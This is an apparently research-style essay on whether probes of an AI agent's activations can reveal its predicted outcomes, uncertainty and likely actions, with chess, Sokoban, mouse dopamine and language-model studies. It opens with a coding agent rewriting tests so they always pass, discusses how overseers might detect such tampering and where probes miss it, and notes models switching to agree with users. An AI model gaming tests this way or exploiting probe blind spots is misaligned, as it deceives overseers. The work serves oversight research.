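The difference between reward and outcome matters most when the reward comes from a measurement that the agent can tamper with. Suppose a coding agent is rewarded when a program's tests pass. It can try to fix a bug in the program or rewrite the tests so that they always pass.

| Plan | Chance the program works | Chance the tests pass | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
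| Fix the bug | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Rewrite the tests | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A perfectly accurate value probe gives the second plan the higher score. An overseer who took that score as a forecast of success would approve the tampering and might reject the honest attempt.

A probe trained to predict success could make the same mistake. If the training data has no cases where the agent tampered with the tests, "the program works" and "the tests pass" have the same labels, so the probe may have learned either. To separate them, the experimenter needs cases where the tests pass but the program is broken. For code, a second set of tests that the agent can't edit could identify some of these cases. For the diamond in the vault, nobody has the equivalent labels when the tampering is well hidden.

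An overseer with reliable probes for both expected reward and whether the program will work could compare their readings to look for tampering. An ordinary failure would give low readings on both, while a high expected reward with a low chance of a working program would suggest tampering. But value equivalence limits this method too. The agent's reward depends only on the tests, so the agent may never have learned to predict whether the program works. A probe would then find no sign that the program was going to fail, even if the agent was about to break it.

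## Can probes recover an agent's uncertainty about outcomes?

Actions with very different prospects can have the same expected reward. In chess, where a draw counts as half a point, an expected score of 0.5 may mean a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing. A probe for the most likely outcome has a similar limitation, because "the vase will stay whole" is the correct reading whether the chance of that is 51% or 99%. An overseer deciding whether to allow an action needs to know how likely the bad outcome is, which requires a distribution over outcomes.

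### Where a reading of 60% can come from

Suppose a probe gives a 60% chance that a robot's next move will break a vase. This reading could arise in three ways.

| Source of the uncertainty | Best possible forecast | Robot's forecast | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world is random | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The robot is ignorant | 0% or 100% | 60% | 60% |
| The probe is ignorant | 0% or 100% | 0% or 100% | 60% |

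In the random world, a bump breaks a vase 60% of the time, and no better prediction is possible. The ignorant robot lives in a world where porcelain always breaks and steel never does, but it can't see which vases are porcelain and has learned only that 60% of them are. In the last case, the robot can see the material and is certain of the result, but the probe fails to find this information in the activations and predicts the overall share of vases that break.

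Researchers often measure uncertainty by the entropy of a probe's output, which for two outcomes is

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

It is 0.97 bits in all three cases, even though the robot in the last case has no uncertainty. So a badly trained probe can make a confident agent look unsure.

The uncertainty in a probe's output usually combines randomness in the world, the agent's own uncertainty and the probe's errors. Suppose a robot handles porcelain and steel objects equally often, and porcelain breaks 90% of the time and steel 10%. The robot's camera identifies the material correctly seven times in eight, so the robot's forecast of breakage is either 80% or 20%. The probe identifies which forecast the robot has made correctly two times in three, so its reading is either 60% or 40%. The entropy of the outcome is 0.47 bits given the material, 0.72 given the robot's forecast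 and 0.97 given the probe's reading. About half of the 0.97 bits comes from the world, a quarter from the robot's uncertainty about the material and a quarter from the probe's errors, but an experimenter who sees only the probe's output can't separate these contributions. For example, if the entropy of a decoded belief rises after a model has reasoned, the model may have become less certain or the probe may have become worse at decoding its belief.

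Recomputation causes the opposite error, because a powerful probe that works out the material for itself will look more certain than the robot is.

### Agents that output a distribution

Some agents predict a distribution by design. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on Atari games to predict the whole distribution of the total future reward $Z$ instead of its average. The value equation then becomes a statement about distributions:

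$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r + \gamma Z(s',a')$$

The symbol $\overset{D}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. For each action, the network outputs probabilities for 51 fixed totals, spaced evenly from −10 to 10. After each step, the training program takes the distribution predicted for the next state, multiplies every total by the discount and adds the reward just received. The new totals rarely match the fixed ones, so the program splits each probability between the two nearest fixed totals. For a new total of 0.5, three quarters of the probability goes to 0.4 and one quarter to 0.8. The network learns to output the resulting distribution.

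The agent still chooses the action with the highest average, but its predictions contain more information than an average. At one point in Space Invaders, three of the actions would have made the agent fire too early and eventually lose, and the distributions for those actions put significant probability on a total of 0. In Pong, the prediction had two peaks because the exact timing of a point depends on parts of the machine's memory that the agent can't observe.

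Bellemare and colleagues write that these distributions describe randomness in the agent's interactions with its environment, not the agent's uncertainty about that environment. The distinction is less clear in Pong, which is deterministic but has timing that looks random because the agent's view is limited. Some of the spread reflects neither randomness nor uncertainty, since the predicted distributions were often close to bell curves even in deterministic games. The researchers attribute this to how their method combines discounting with a fixed set of possible totals.

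Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, reversed the design by fixing the probabilities and letting the totals move. Their network outputs $N$ totals, each with probability $1/N$, and trains each one to sit at a particular quantile $\tau$ of the distribution. The loss depends on $u$, the actual total minus the predicted one:

$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,(\tau - \mathbf{1}_{u<0})$$

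For $\tau = 0.9$, a prediction that is 1 point too low has a loss of 0.9, and one that is 1 point too high has a loss of 0.1. Training therefore raises the prediction until 90% of the actual totals fall below it. With four outputs, the predictions are −1, −1, 3 and 3 for the gamble between 3 and −1, and 1, 1, 1 and 1 for the action that always earns 1 point. The median score on Atari games was a third higher than with fixed totals.

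Neither design measures how little the agent knows. In an unfamiliar state, the network still outputs a distribution, which may be narrow and wrong.

Leela's chess networks have a simpler version of this. Besides move probabilities, they output the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

| Position | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked endgame | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |
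| Attack that succeeds or fails | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |

The even odds in the second row reflect what the network can't calculate and how the players vary in the games it learned from. They don't come from chance in the rules, because every chess position has one definite result with perfect play. The output doesn't show which moves or boards would lead to the win or the loss.

### Decoding a distribution from the brains of mice

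A distribution can also be spread across many units, with no single unit encoding it. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, recovered a distribution from dopamine cells in mice. These cells fire faster than usual when a reward is larger than expected and slower when it is smaller. In the standard theory, the expected reward is the same average for every cell. The researchers proposed that it differs between cells because they differ in how strongly they weight good surprises relative to bad ones.

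Suppose a unit raises its prediction by $\alpha^+$ times the error after a good surprise and lowers it by $\alpha^-$ times the error after a bad one. With $\tau = \alpha^+/(\alpha^+ + \alpha^-)$, the prediction settles at the value $e$ where the two pulls balance:

$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}[\max(R-e,\,0)] = (1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(e-R,\,0)]$$

Statisticians call $e$ an *expectile*. Three units with different biases can tell the opening example's two actions apart.

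| Bias $\tau$ | Surely 1 | 3 or −1 with equal chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (pessimistic) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 (neutral) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 (optimistic) | 1 | 2 |

The neutral unit learns the average and can't distinguish the actions, but the spread between the other two can.

The decoding ran this reasoning backwards:

1. The mice received water in one of seven amounts, chosen at random, while the experimenters recorded 40 dopamine cells.
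2. For each cell, the researchers found the *reversal point*, the amount at which its response changed from below its usual rate to above it. This was the cell's prediction, $e$.
3. They measured how steeply the response rose above that point and fell below it, which gave the cell's bias, $\tau$.
4. A program searched for the distribution of rewards that best fitted all the pairs of $e$ and $\tau$.

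The same 5-microlitre reward made 13 cells fire significantly above their usual rate and 10 significantly below it. Reversal points measured on half of the trials had a correlation of 0.58 with those measured on the other half, so the differences between cells weren't just noise. The more optimistic cells also had higher reversal points, as the theory requires. The decoded distribution reproduced several peaks of the true one, which the same procedure couldn't do with simulated cells that all learned the average.

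In a second task, different smells signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water, and the probabilities that best fitted the cells were close to the true ones. This test is more convincing than the first because the experimenters varied the randomness and the decoded distribution changed with it. The main weakness is that the search assumes the cells encode expectiles. The search also pooled cells from several animals, although the largest set from a single mouse had the same diversity. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar link between the predictions and biases of cells in primates.

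Without labels for the distribution, an experimenter could apply the method to an artificial network by varying the reward and measuring each unit's reversal point and slopes. But the units would have to respond to reward errors with different biases, and it isn't obvious why training a network only to predict averages would produce those biases. Even if it did, the method would recover a distribution of rewards but not the states of the world that produce them.

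### Scoring a probe's probabilities

For other networks, the experimenter has to train a probe to output probabilities, and the choice of score matters. A *proper scoring rule* gives the lowest expected penalty to a forecaster who reports the true probability. The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast $q$ and the outcome $y$ (1 or 0), is one example. If the true probability is $p$, then

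$$\mathbb{E}\left[(q-y)^2\right] = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term is zero only when $q = p$, and the second comes from the remaining randomness. The absolute difference $|q-y|$ isn't proper. With $p = 0.7$, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.30, so training on this penalty would push the probe towards false certainty. Under the Brier score, the expected penalties are 0.21 and 0.30, so the correct forecast scores better. The log loss used to define usable information is also proper.

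A probe trained with a proper scoring rule can learn probabilities from single outcomes if the data contain enough similar cases. Running the agent repeatedly from the same state gives less noisy labels. For example, Choi and colleagues use the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt as the label for their value probe.

A *calibration curve* then compares the forecasts with what happened. Of all the cases where the probe said about 70%, about 70% should have turned out that way. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the forecasts into bins and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases $n_b$ in the bin:

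$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{observed rate}_b - \text{average forecast}_b\,\right|$$

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half of all vases break, a probe that always outputs 50% has an ECE of 0, though its Brier score is a poor 0.25. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, since it depends only on how the forecasts are ranked. Halving every forecast leaves it unchanged. Good calibration means that an overseer can take the probabilities at face value on similar cases, but it doesn't mean that they are the agent's own. The probe at the start of this section was perfectly calibrated, yet it missed the robot's certainty.

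### Worlds with known randomness

A better test uses a world where the experimenter can calculate what an ideal observer should believe. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six language models long strings of letters from hidden Markov models. These are simple machines that move at random between a few hidden states and emit a letter at each step. An ideal observer who sees only the letters holds a probability for each hidden state, and updates this list $\eta$ after every letter $x$:

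$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The researchers used 40 such machines and sequences of 20,000 letters. Linear probes recovered the correct probabilities with an $R^2$ that peaked between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the machine, while probes trained on shuffled beliefs did extremely badly. The models' predictions became much worse when the researchers wrote an unrelated belief into the part of the activations that the probe read, but stayed about as good as before when they wrote in the appropriate belief.

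This is strong evidence that a probe can recover a whole distribution, including how spread out it is. However, the distribution is over a hidden state in the present, and the models took no actions. The models' own predictions were also less accurate than predictions based on the decoded beliefs would be. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a program that remembers only the last three to five letters. The probes may therefore have recovered sharper beliefs than the models used in their predictions.

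An equivalent test for agents could use a slippery version of Sokoban, in which the colour of the floor shows how likely a push is to work. If the agent tries to push a box three times in the same direction, the probe should recover the probability of each distance the box could move.

| Chance that each push works | 0 squares | 1 square | 2 squares | 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
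| 80% | 0.8% | 9.6% | 38.4% | 51.2% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The experimenter would leave some colours out of the probe's training and check whether the decoded spread was still right for them. Hiding the colour on some levels would add to the agent's ignorance without changing the floor. The experimenter could estimate the probe's own contribution by training the same kind of probe on an agent that outputs its distribution openly and comparing the two. Chung and colleagues made a quarter of the actions in Sokoban fail at random, but they scored predictions as right or wrong and didn't check probabilities. No published study appears to have tested an agent's predicted states in this way.

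### Calibrated forecasts of success

Language-model studies have come closer to calibrated predictions, though mostly about whether an answer will be correct. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a linear probe on activations from the point between a model's reasoning and its answer. They compared the probe's probabilities with the model's stated confidence. They trained the probe only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested it on that set and three others. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

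| Questions | Correct answers | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The EntityQuestions result is impressive because the model did far worse there than on the training questions, and the probe's forecasts fell accordingly. The probe's Brier score was 0.097, about half the 0.196 from always forecasting the model's actual accuracy of 26.7%. On SimpleQA, however, always forecasting 0% would have given a lower ECE than the probe's. On maths problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

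The probe was much worse at comparing several answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.65, so a prediction of 70% mostly reflects how often the model gets similar questions right. Similarly, the early probes for run failure mostly detected hard tasks.

A probe can also be well calibrated on average and still fail to detect a particular kind of mistake. If it assigns 90% confidence to each of a hundred answers and ninety are correct, it is calibrated, even if the other ten all contain the same mistake. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found this general pattern in a confidence probe that was calibrated overall but whose forecasts differed between types of failure. This is possible because wrong solutions were the minority.

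It is also unclear how much of this information comes specifically from the activations. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a linear probe had a Brier score of 0.184 after Platt scaling, which recalibrates forecasts on separate data. The best confidence measure computed from the model's outputs had a score of 0.187. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that after 48 tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same text did about as well across questions. The activations still held a signal that distinguished two answers to the same question, which is better evidence of a forecast about the particular attempt.

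In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how often a model solves a problem over repeated attempts, using activations from before it writes anything. This rate is closer to a true probability than a single success or failure is. The rank correlation between the probe's forecasts and the measured rates was 0.64 for two small maths models. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the researchers raised the model's reasoning effort. More of the outcome may depend on what happens during longer reasoning, which would make it harder to predict beforehand. The measured rates were also noisy because GPT-OSS made only five attempts at each problem, which gives a standard error of 13 percentage points for a problem it solves 90% of the time. Rank correlation also does not measure whether the probe's forecasts are calibrated.

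An overseer may not need a precise probability if the probe raises an alarm only when its prediction is reliable. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) uses *conformal prediction*, which sets the alarm's threshold using held-out cases so that the error rate on similar cases stays below a chosen limit. Its probes predict behaviours such as declining to answer or breaking a required format before the model writes its first token. The guarantee applies to the average error rate across cases, so a probe can still do badly on a rare type of prompt.

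There is less evidence that models represent several possible futures at once. Path-finding models contain information about correct routes they don't take, but that information isn't a probability that the model will take a route or that a particular event would happen along it.

### Single answers in chess and Sokoban

The main chess and Sokoban experiments mostly don't test whether probes can recover uncertainty. Both games are deterministic, and the labels give one correct answer for each puzzle or square. Jenner and colleagues also removed most of the uncertain cases by keeping only puzzles where the opponent's reply was fairly obvious and the network strongly favoured the solution. If their probe gave two squares 50% each, the network might be uncertain, or the probe might have failed to recover the network's choice.

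Sokoban networks sometimes represent two options at once. In the level with two equally good routes, "down" and "right" were about equally active on the box's square before one suppressed the other. The environment was fully predictable, so the only uncertainty was which route the network would choose, though an experimenter could mistake the equal activity for a 50% forecast. Nobody has shown that such activity behaves like a probability.

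In chess, the opponent could supply the missing randomness. An experimenter could collect positions where Leela's move probabilities, computed after the first move, are split between two replies, for example 70 to 30 or 50 to 50. A probe on activations from before the first move should then recover these proportions in new positions more accurately than a probe given only the board and the move.

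## Does an agent act on the outcome it predicts?

Overseers want to read an agent's predictions partly because they expect the agent to act on them. But a prediction may have no effect on the agent's choice, or too weak an effect to decide it. For example, a chess network's activations could contain a line that ends in checkmate without the network playing it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek report thousands of chess puzzles in which the Leela network finds the winning move in a middle layer and then plays a different move.

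### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues. They used the *logit lens* to find out which move the network favoured partway through its computation. This method passes a middle layer's activations directly to the network's output stage, which shows roughly what the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. The logit lens has no trained parts of its own, so unlike a probe it can't learn to solve the puzzle itself.

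The method needs an adjustment for Leela, because each layer rescales the residual stream after adding to it:

$$h'_\ell = \text{Norm}\big(\alpha h_{\ell-1} + \text{Att}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big), \qquad h_\ell = \text{Norm}\big(\alpha h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant of about 2.34. To read out a layer, the researchers set the attention and MLP terms of all later layers to zero. They kept the rescaling but left out the constants it usually adds, so the activations reach the output stage in approximately the form that stage normally receives.

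The decoded moves improve with depth. When the researchers played the layers (numbered 0 to 14) against one another, layer 5 had a rating of 993, layer 10 had 1082, layer 13 had 1670 and the full network had 2268. In one puzzle, the first few layers favoured captures, and layers 9 and 10 favoured a check that loses the queen for nothing. The winning knight sacrifice had a clear lead after layer 13, with a probability of 49%, and reached 88% in the final output.

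### Forgotten puzzles

In a *forgotten puzzle*, the right first move is the top choice after some middle layer but not in the final output. In one example, the right first move is a queen sacrifice, which had a probability of 57% after layer 13 but 36.0% in the final output, just behind a pawn move at 36.1%.

Filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, so the network drops the solution in 27% of the combined set. In every forgotten puzzle, it gives more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier ones have been played, so it could finish the line if someone else started it. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one.

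Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found similar but somewhat smaller effects. Patching the third move's target square again lowered the right move's log odds by an unusually large amount, as did zeroing the single weight in attention head L12H12 that carries information from the third move's target square to the first's. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so these puzzles may just be harder to decode.

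The probes received the target square of the right first move, which the network doesn't play. The third move they decode is therefore part of a counterfactual future, not the on-policy one. But the network gives the rejected first move a median probability of 15.9%, so the result may not extend to moves with very low probability. *Before the Choice* looked for unchosen paths in a language model's activations and found no clear signal. With pairs of worlds matched to exclude simpler cues, decoding accuracy was 52.1%, against 50% for guessing.

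A middle layer can also favour the right move without look-ahead. Three quarters of the solutions begin with a check, so a weak player who likes checks would find some of them. To estimate how often the network needs look-ahead, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which layer 13 still favoured the right move and patching had detected look-ahead. They zeroed attention weights and read out layer 13 again.

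| Weights set to zero | Right move loses first place |
|---|---|
| Third target to first target, in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Third target to first target, in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| Largest other weight in each of those two heads | 7.5% |

These figures are lower bounds, since the information may also travel by other routes. But look-ahead has been directly shown to be necessary in fewer than half of these cases. In the rest, a middle layer may have found the right move with or without look-ahead.

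### What the value output foresees

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's win/draw/loss output gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose. Both values were measured by making the move on the board and feeding the resulting position to the network. The result therefore shows that the network can evaluate each position once it arises, but not that it foresaw the better outcome and ignored it when choosing its move.

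At the puzzle position, the value output gives an average winning chance of 21.6%, with 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the right move, the winning chance rises to 75.6%. The low figure makes sense as a forecast of the network's own play, which averages over the moves it might make. Weighting the winning chance after each legal move by the network's probability for that move gives 23.0%, close to the direct reading. The right move contributes only 12.8 points of this because the network gives it a probability of 16.9%. The value output is therefore a better guide than the third-move probe to how the game would go, since it takes the network's likely mistake into account.

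### A late preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the last layers override the solution because they favour safe play. To measure this, they used Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine that scores concepts such as king safety separately. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a concept $c$ on average:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\left[c(s_m) - c(s)\right]$$

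Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, and $s_m$ is the position after that move. Across 10,000 positions from ordinary games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent. The late layers gave more weight to moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This is sensible in most positions but often wrong in puzzles, where the solution may be to give up a queen.

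The researchers tested the explanation by steering the network. They used ordinary games to compute the direction in layer 13's activations that increases the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats, then moved the activations the opposite way on all 64 squares. They chose how far to move them using a general set of 10,000 puzzles. With this steering, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that weren't in the general set.

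With steering, the network solved 519 puzzles in the general set that it had failed before, but failed 129 that it had solved. Its success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Steering along random directions helped much less.

The recovery is good evidence that a preference for safety affects which move the network chooses. It is weaker evidence that steering restored a solution that look-ahead had already found, because making the network more aggressive helps with puzzles generally. The same change solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. An experiment that steered layer 2 gives some support for the override. Among 240 forgotten puzzles that it recovered, about three quarters of the right move's gain in log odds came in the final layer, where the researchers think the override happens. They haven't identified the weights responsible.

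Training would have favoured the solutions to the forgotten puzzles if those positions had come up, which they probably didn't. Leela's network learns to imitate how often a search visits each move, so the researchers ran the original training search on every forgotten puzzle. The right move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the top choice in 99.4% of puzzles. The network seems to have learned a preference for safe moves that works in ordinary games, and to have applied it to these puzzles, where it fails.

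Language models sometimes show a similar pattern. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studies prompts whose example labels can override the meaning of the text. In a 16-layer Llama model, the logit lens found the correct answer almost every time in layers 9 to 11. By layer 14 the rate had fallen to 0%, compared with 49% in a control condition. The pattern may depend on model size. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found signs that models with 2 and 7 billion parameters move towards the correct answer and then switch to agreeing with the user. It found no such switch in a 70-billion-parameter model.

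### The belief-action gap

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an agent's actions fit its decoded beliefs. Following the grid-world set-up of Arghal and colleagues, the researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid that it could see in full. They recorded 3,194 decisions.

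They trained probes to decode the agent's square, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Combining the probes' outputs gives a belief $\hat q(s)$, a probability for each possible state. They also needed to know how much the agent values each state, so they fitted a value function $g$ that makes the agent's observed moves as likely as possible. The belief-action gap is the expected value lost by taking action $a$ instead of the best single action under the decoded belief:

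$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

The rule $T(s,a)$ gives the state that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the decoded belief is 75% that the agent is just below the key and 25% that the agent is just to the left of the key. Collecting the key is worth 8 and missing it is worth 4.

| Where the agent stands | Belief | Value of "up" | Value of "right" |
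|---|---|---|---|
| Below the key | 75% | 8 | 4 |
| Left of the key | 25% | 4 | 8 |
| Expected value | | 7 | 5 |

If the agent goes right, the gap is 7 − 5 = 2. An agent that knew its square would always collect the key and get 8, so this knowledge is worth 8 − 7 = 1. Okcu and colleagues also measure this quantity, which they call the value of perfect state information.

They compared the model's move after reasoning with the move it made when forced to answer immediately.

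| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the agent's actions fitted the decoded beliefs better, although the beliefs became less precise. On states that the probes hadn't seen in training, accuracy fell from 34.8% to 13.1% for the agent's exact square and from 100% to 89.5% for whether it held the key. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't improve consistency simply by making the model's beliefs about the grid more precise.

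However, a vaguer belief can shrink the gap on its own. If the belief in the example changed from 75–25 to 50–50, both actions would have an expected value of 6. The gap for going right would then be 0, even though the agent took the same action, and the value of perfect information would rise from 1 to 2. After reasoning, the measured gap also fell and the measured value of perfect information also rose. The researchers also fitted the value function separately before and after reasoning. It predicted 29.2% of the moves before and 45.2% after, and a function that fits the moves better will tend to give them a smaller gap. Some of the fall in the gap may therefore come from the measurement, even if reasoning also made the agent more consistent.

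The probes decode only the present state, and the experimenters' rule $T$ determines what each action would lead to, so the gap doesn't measure whether the agent acts on a predicted consequence. An agent with an accurate belief could choose badly because it never worked out where its move led, or because it foresaw the result and ignored it. The gap would be the same in both cases.

Three of the recorded mistakes are closer to cases where the model foresaw the consequence of its action. In each, the model tried to walk into a wall, but when the researchers asked it separately about the same grid, it correctly answered that the square was blocked. It might not have worked this out when it made the move, though. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a similar "knowing-doing gap" in a task where models calculate a score for each option before choosing. Their calculations identified the best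 option in 89% of cases, but the models often didn't choose it.

### Settling on a move midway through the reasoning

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and made it choose a move. The point of *commitment* is the earliest one after which the model's preferred move never changes. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify where the model stated its final choice in the text. Commitment came before that statement in about 99.9% of these decisions, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

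An overseer can't tell at the time whether the model has committed to a move, because commitment depends on what the model does later. Even when the model gave its final choice a probability above 90%, it later switched away from that choice in 8.9% of cases. Changes in its preferred move also had little to do with its reported beliefs. Of 682 such changes, only 14 coincided with a change in the correctness of any of six answers about the grid.

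To find out what controls the choice, the researchers edited the reasoning text. In separate tests, they edited the activations on the text's last 12 tokens to try to switch the model to a particular move.

| Intervention | Switches to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Adding a sentence that recommends the second choice, final move below 70% | 100% |
| The same, final move at 95% or more | 62.5% |
| Replacing all activations on the last 12 tokens | 20.8% |
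| Adding a direction associated with the move | 3.6% |
| Adding a random direction | 3.6% |

The activations at this location predicted how decided the model was with a rank correlation of 0.77, against 0.64 for a length-based baseline. But how decided a model is doesn't determine which move it favours, so it isn't surprising that edits there gave little control over the move. The model also still had access to all the earlier reasoning, which the edits left unchanged. Okcu and colleagues don't conclude that the information is unused, and they had no steering direction known to work on this model for comparison.

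### Forecasting behaviour from a decoded prediction

To infer an agent's action from the outcome it predicts, an overseer must also know which outcomes the agent favours. The original robot loses nothing by breaking the vase and would drive on, so an overseer who decoded "vase will break" from its activations and expected it to go around would be wrong. Leela's network favours both winning and safety, and safety can outweigh winning even when the winning line is in the activations. A forecaster who assumed that the network plays every solution it represents would be wrong on every forgotten puzzle where it represents one.

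The activations may even reveal the best action more clearly than the action the agent takes. In another grid with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues trained the same value model on activations with two sets of labels. It predicted the best move 96.0% of the time but the agent's actual move only 45.4%. This gap is partly the recomputation problem, since the best move follows from the state, while the agent's choices are partly random. Either way, a model trained on correct moves would be a poor guide to what the agent will do, even if it identified the best move very accurately.

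A simpler explanation for such a mismatch is that the agent may never use the information the probe reads, which is Belinkov's objection to probing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' tokens, but patching those tokens did not affect the answer. In middle layers, patching them changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

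This explanation can't account for all the forgotten puzzles, because cutting the look-ahead connection lowers the probability of the right move. In those cases the network uses the information but still favors another move. The explanation could still hold for the decoded beliefs in the grid world. Testing it would require changing the decoded square or key and checking whether the model's move changed to match. If the move didn't change, that would be only weak evidence for the explanation, as Taufeeque and colleagues' results in Sokoban suggested. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, in every model tested, the direction that best decodes a concept is not the one that best steers it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes directions that change a model's behaviour although none of the decoders tested could read them. An overseer who finds no sign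 of a prediction therefore can't assume that the agent isn't acting on one.

An experimenter who uses a probe to forecast an agent's actions should measure how often the agent does what the reading suggests, including in cases where the agent fails. Jenner and colleagues tested their probe only on puzzles that the network solves, where the decoded line and the played line are the same by design. The forecast should also be a probability. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) illustrates this with a model that always chooses the first of two options, although the score it gives the second reveals exactly which option is correct. Leela's dropped solutions likewise keep a median probability of 15.9%, so a version of the network that sampled its moves from these probabilities would play many of them.

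Small changes can also bring a dropped solution back. When Sandmann and colleagues gave Leela its usual search, it played the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles after searching only 8 positions, and in 99.1% after searching 2,048. An overseer who decoded a harmful plan that an agent wasn't following would have reason to worry about what it might do with more time to search.
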